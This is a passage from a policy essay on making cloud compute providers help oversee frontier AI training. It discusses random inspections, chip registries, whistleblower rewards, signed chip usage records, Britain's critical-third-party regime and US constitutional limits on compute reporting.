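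The inspector must not choose which jobs to check from a list the provider has written, because the provider can leave jobs off it. Heim and colleagues also suggest a chip registry, in which companies would have to report sales and transfers of advanced chips. An inspector could then choose clusters from the registry at random and ask what each had been used for.

Suppose the registry lists 40 large clusters and the regulator inspects 10 of them each year. The regulator would have a 25% chance of finding a single hidden run. If the provider hid runs in four different clusters, the chance of finding at least one would be about 70%. In the earlier invented example, where a provider had $800 million in profit at stake, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 25% would reduce the necessary penalty from $8 billion to $3.2 billion.

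The direct cost of inspections should be modest. If five specialists spent two weeks on each inspection at $100 an hour, ten inspections would cost $400,000. Even ten times that would be small next to the $246 million price of one large run. Hiring people who understand these systems would probably be harder than paying them, since the regulator would be competing for them with the companies it inspects.

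Outside auditors could do some of the compliance checks, but an auditor that the provider chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it. The government should choose the auditor or at least approve the choice. TD Bank ignored warnings for years, which suggests that each correction should also have a deadline, with an automatic penalty for missing it.

### Whistleblowers and separation of functions

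If a provider and a developer agree on a false story, an inspector may not catch them. An engineer who helped prepare the story could report them, so Heim and colleagues propose a whistleblower scheme for closely linked companies.

California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers employed by frontier developers but doesn't appear to protect engineers at a separate cloud company. Protection from dismissal also may not be enough for someone who could lose a career in a small industry. The United States pays people who report money laundering between 10% and 30% of the penalties collected in large cases. Under the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule, the maximum fine for hiding a $246 million training run would have been about $492 million, so a similar reward would have been between $49 million and $148 million. The offender's fine would cover the reward, but the government would also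 have to investigate false or malicious tips.

In the longer term, Heim and colleagues want rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Where a provider also competes with its customers, the law could at least separate its staff. For example, Google employees who checked Anthropic's training runs wouldn't report to the head of cloud sales or share what they learned with the Gemini team. Google's board would set their budget, so executives couldn't underfund them as TD's did.

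In 2003, ten investment banks paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their analysts had recommended companies' shares to help win business from those companies. The settlement required the banks to separate analysts from the staff who arranged deals, and to stop paying analysts for bringing in that business. A similar rule for cloud providers would duplicate some staff and reduce cooperation between engineers. Everyone would also still work for the same parent company, whose profits depend on the customer.

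Heim and colleagues mention a stronger measure: using antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the greatest temptation to collude. This could deprive developers of investment they depend on, and it wouldn't solve the whole problem, because Oracle would need OpenAI's payments even if it owned no OpenAI shares.

### Legal protection and appeals

A provider that fears a lawsuit may hesitate to stop a dangerous customer. American law protects banks from being sued by customers they report for suspicious activity. A cloud law could similarly protect a provider that acted in good faith, followed a published procedure and used the least disruptive measure available. The law would have to override contracts that rule this out, like CoreWeave's with OpenAI.

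Too much protection would be dangerous, since a provider could use a weak suspicion to delay a rival. Heim and colleagues therefore want an appeal process alongside any power to halt training. For example, a provider could freeze a training job for 48 hours, but only an independent tribunal could extend the freeze. If the job used 38,000 chips rented at $3 an hour each, the first 48 hours would affect about $5.5 million in rental value. The developer's users would keep their service unless the finished model was itself dangerous.

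The main cost is the tribunal, which would need technical experts available at short notice. Banks are only a partial precedent, because their legal protection covers the reports they make, and customers who lose an account often have no quick way to challenge the decision.

### Common rules across countries

Egan and Heim want countries to align their rules so that developers have less reason to move to a country with laxer ones. Heim and colleagues suggest a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force sets standards and has countries evaluate one another. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which can make foreign banks reluctant to deal with those countries.

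Privacy law would complicate any such agreement. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues propose that an American provider could report on a customer to the allied government where the customer is based. If a French company rented chips from AWS, for example, AWS would report to France, which would share an agreed part of the information with the United States.

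Some governments may prefer to attract AI companies with weak rules, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. Heim and colleagues think the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that join the scheme. This would give the agreement some force, but it could also damage the American chip industry, and it would work only while the United States and its allies make the best chips. American export rules already make exporters ask how some foreign data centres check their customers, but these rules are aimed mainly at China and aren't based on a common standard among countries.

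### Definitions that follow the chips

Companies could avoid a law that applies only to "infrastructure as a service" by selling the same computing under another name. Egan and Heim suggest defining a compute provider as anyone who gives access to computing power, and leaving room to include companies that supply hardware or use their own chips internally.

The duty could fall on any company that operates a cluster above a certain size, whether it rents out the machines, leases them or trains its own models on them. That would cover SpaceX, Google's own AI teams and the partners that run sites for Anthropic. If two companies shared control, the law could make both responsible until they told the regulator which one would keep the records. It would also have to count clusters under common ownership together, so that no company could avoid the duty by dividing one site among several subsidiaries.

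Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had a fast enough network, even if they never rented it to anyone. President Trump revoked the order before anyone could learn whether such reports would stay reliable over several years.

American financial regulators have more experience with this kind of definition. They regulate anyone who transmits money for others, whatever the business calls itself, and in 2013 they explained that this included many cryptocurrency exchanges. A broad definition is more burdensome, because some companies will be unsure whether it covers them. For example, a weather service with a large supercomputer might have to file a short report explaining what the machine is for. The law could then exempt it from further duties.

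### Records the provider can't edit

A provider that reports one job accurately can still mislead a regulator by leaving out another. Heim and colleagues suggest having customers send signed proofs straight to the regulator, an idea that could be extended to the provider's own reports. The chips would sign a count of their operations and encrypt it so that only the regulator could read it. The provider would pass on the file but couldn't change it.

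A provider could still fail to send a chip's record, so the regulator would need the chip registry to know how many records to expect. If a million chips each sent one record a day and 0.1% failed for innocent reasons, 1,000 records would be missing every day. The regulator couldn't investigate them all, but it could look for a cluster where many chips stopped sending records at the same time.

The signed count wouldn't show whether a job was dangerous. It would also depend on the chip's security, because anyone who extracted the signing key could forge records. Manufacturers would have to design and test the feature, and chips without it would stay in use for years. Nobody has run a national scheme or published a reliable estimate of what one would cost. Random inspections could begin much sooner and would still be useful for checking that the chips in the building matched the registry.

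### Direct supervision in Britain

Britain now supervises four cloud providers directly, though for financial stability rather than AI safety. HM Treasury's *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022) says the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud companies could increase financial risks unless regulators had more direct oversight. If AWS failed, many banks could stop working at once, and no single bank could do much about it.

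The Treasury designated the European or British subsidiaries of Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's and Oracle's cloud businesses as critical third parties on 10 July 2026. Three financial regulators began overseeing them on 13 July, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) confirmed. The process took almost five years and included a new law in 2023 and detailed rules in 2024.

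Each provider must assess itself every year against the regulators' rules and test how it would cope with disruption. The Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) insists that "self-assessment does not mean self-regulation". The regulators can also

- demand information, including from other companies in the provider's group;
- appoint an outside expert to examine the provider;
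- order the provider to do something, or to stop doing it; and
- publicly censure a provider that breaks the rules.

Several of these powers would suit an AI safety law. A regulator that chooses the expert avoids much of the conflict of interest that arises when a company picks its own auditor. Access to information from the whole group would make it harder for Google to keep records in a company that the law didn't cover. The regulators can also use their formal powers before cooperation has failed.

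But British officials can't use the regime to find out who is training a dangerous model, because it covers only the resilience of services to the financial sector. Its aim could conflict with an AI safety order. If an AI regulator told AWS to switch off a model that British banks relied on, the financial regulators would want to know how the banks would keep working. A government with both kinds of rule would have to decide in advance which regulator had the final say.

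All four companies publicly accepted the new oversight, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. AWS said it supported the aim of a robust financial system, and Microsoft said it was fully committed to complying. But banks already want reliable cloud services, so these rules mostly require what helps providers sell. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a duty to report their largest AI customers. The supervision is also too new for anyone to know whether it prevents failures.

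The European Union has a similar system. In November 2025 it named 19 technology companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical to finance (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025). British and European regulators then signed an agreement to cooperate (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech*, 2026). British regulators may also accept some information that a provider has prepared for another authority. This is a small example of countries reducing duplicate paperwork for global cloud companies, on a subject where the countries' interests largely coincide.

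### Would monitoring customers be constitutional?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in a Harvard law journal, argues that under this amendment the government could probably require providers to report how much compute customers use, but probably couldn't make them open customers' encrypted data.

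Lu argues that the Fourth Amendment doesn't bind a company that checks its customers for its own reasons. Courts have accepted, for instance, that Facebook had its own business purpose in looking for images of child abuse. But if a law makes a provider search files it would otherwise leave alone, a court may treat the provider as the government's agent. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 rule avoided this problem because it required providers to report large training runs they knew about, but didn't order them to search for any.

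If providers have to report only what they know, they can choose not to look, but a law that orders them to look is more likely to violate the Constitution.

Lu's next point, about the third-party doctrine, offers a partial solution. Under this doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied it to dialled telephone numbers in 1979, but in 2018 refused to extend it to long-term records of a phone's location. Lu expects courts to leave usage logs and payment details unprotected, like the telephone numbers, but to protect encrypted files. So a law could require every provider to count its customers' chip-hours without making it inspect their work.

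Chip readings and power measurements are harder to classify. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to examine a house with a thermal camera. A cloud customer would have a weaker privacy claim, because a data centre isn't a home and the provider is measuring its own equipment. The claim would be stronger if the readings revealed the design of the customer's model. Courts also disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that only software has flagged, so a regulator shouldn't assume that it's entitled to see data just because a classifier has flagged it.

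Providers could also challenge random inspections in court. In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. An inspection law for data centres could provide a quick hearing, with an order to preserve the records in the meantime.

### Could reporting be compelled speech?

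The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies say things. Courts often allow laws that make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, if the burden is reasonable. Lu thinks a report on the number of operations would pass this test. A duty to judge whether a model could help criminals might not, because the provider would have to give an opinion it has little basis for.

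Lu also argues that the government couldn't make Amazon write software to break its own encryption. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, and in her view such an order would force the company to contradict its promises to customers. The question came up in 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple unlock an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled it. This part of her case is less certain than the rest, because some legal scholars think code that merely performs a function shouldn't count as speech.

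The simplest kind of compute reporting is still possible. Lu recommends limiting reports to objective usage figures and basic customer details, and using technology that proves compliance without revealing anything else. She acknowledges that regulators would then get the information that is easiest to measure, which may not be what best indicates danger.

### Customer privacy and abuse by the state

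Even a constitutional law can expose customers' information to the government. In spring 2026, Issues in Science and Technology published a reply to this worry, which argues that identity checks don't let the government see what customers store or run, and that banks collect and report similar information without putting their customers under surveillance. This is a fair defence of identity checks, but it is less reassuring about usage reports, which could show a government when a company was about to train an important model. The bank comparison is also disputable, since bank reports can contain details of people's payments.

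Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep most records themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects honest customers but gives the provider more discretion to stay silent. As a compromise, providers could send the regulator the same few facts about every very large run, and the regulator would need a court order for anything more.

Governments may also misuse their power. Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services, and that US orders gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. A government could use a reporting scheme to steal trade secrets, or to punish a developer that refused to work with the military. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic makes such punishment easy to imagine.

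The law could reduce this risk by listing the purposes for which officials may use the data and requiring an independent judge to approve any order that cuts off a customer for more than a few days. It could also require the government to publish how many such orders it issues. These safeguards would slow enforcement, and they would be much weaker in a country without independent courts. A global provider might therefore need to refuse some governments' requests while helping others enforce a similar rule.

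### Would it be better to regulate developers directly?

Licences and audits could make it harder for new cloud companies to compete with the hyperscalers. Lawmakers could avoid this by following Britain's financial regime, which designates only the few providers whose failure would matter most. The largest companies then bear costs that their smaller rivals don't. For AI, the duties could begin only when a provider had enough chips for a frontier training run. A small provider that grew past that point would suddenly face higher costs, so the law might give it a year or two to prepare.

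Others might argue that the government should regulate developers directly and leave cloud providers out of it. A developer knows what data it used, what its tests found and whether it plans to release the model, while its provider usually knows none of this. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both put their main duties on developers, and in June 2026 the US government got Fable off the market by sending one order to Anthropic. Direct regulation also covers Google and Meta, which have no outside provider.

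Heim and colleagues agree that developers need their own rules and present provider duties as an addition. A developer's report is more trustworthy if someone else can check it, and even a reluctant provider can supply a bill, a record of how many chips it assigned and the dates of the job. If a developer owns its data centres, the regulator would have to get that information from its own inspectors, the chip manufacturer or the power meter.
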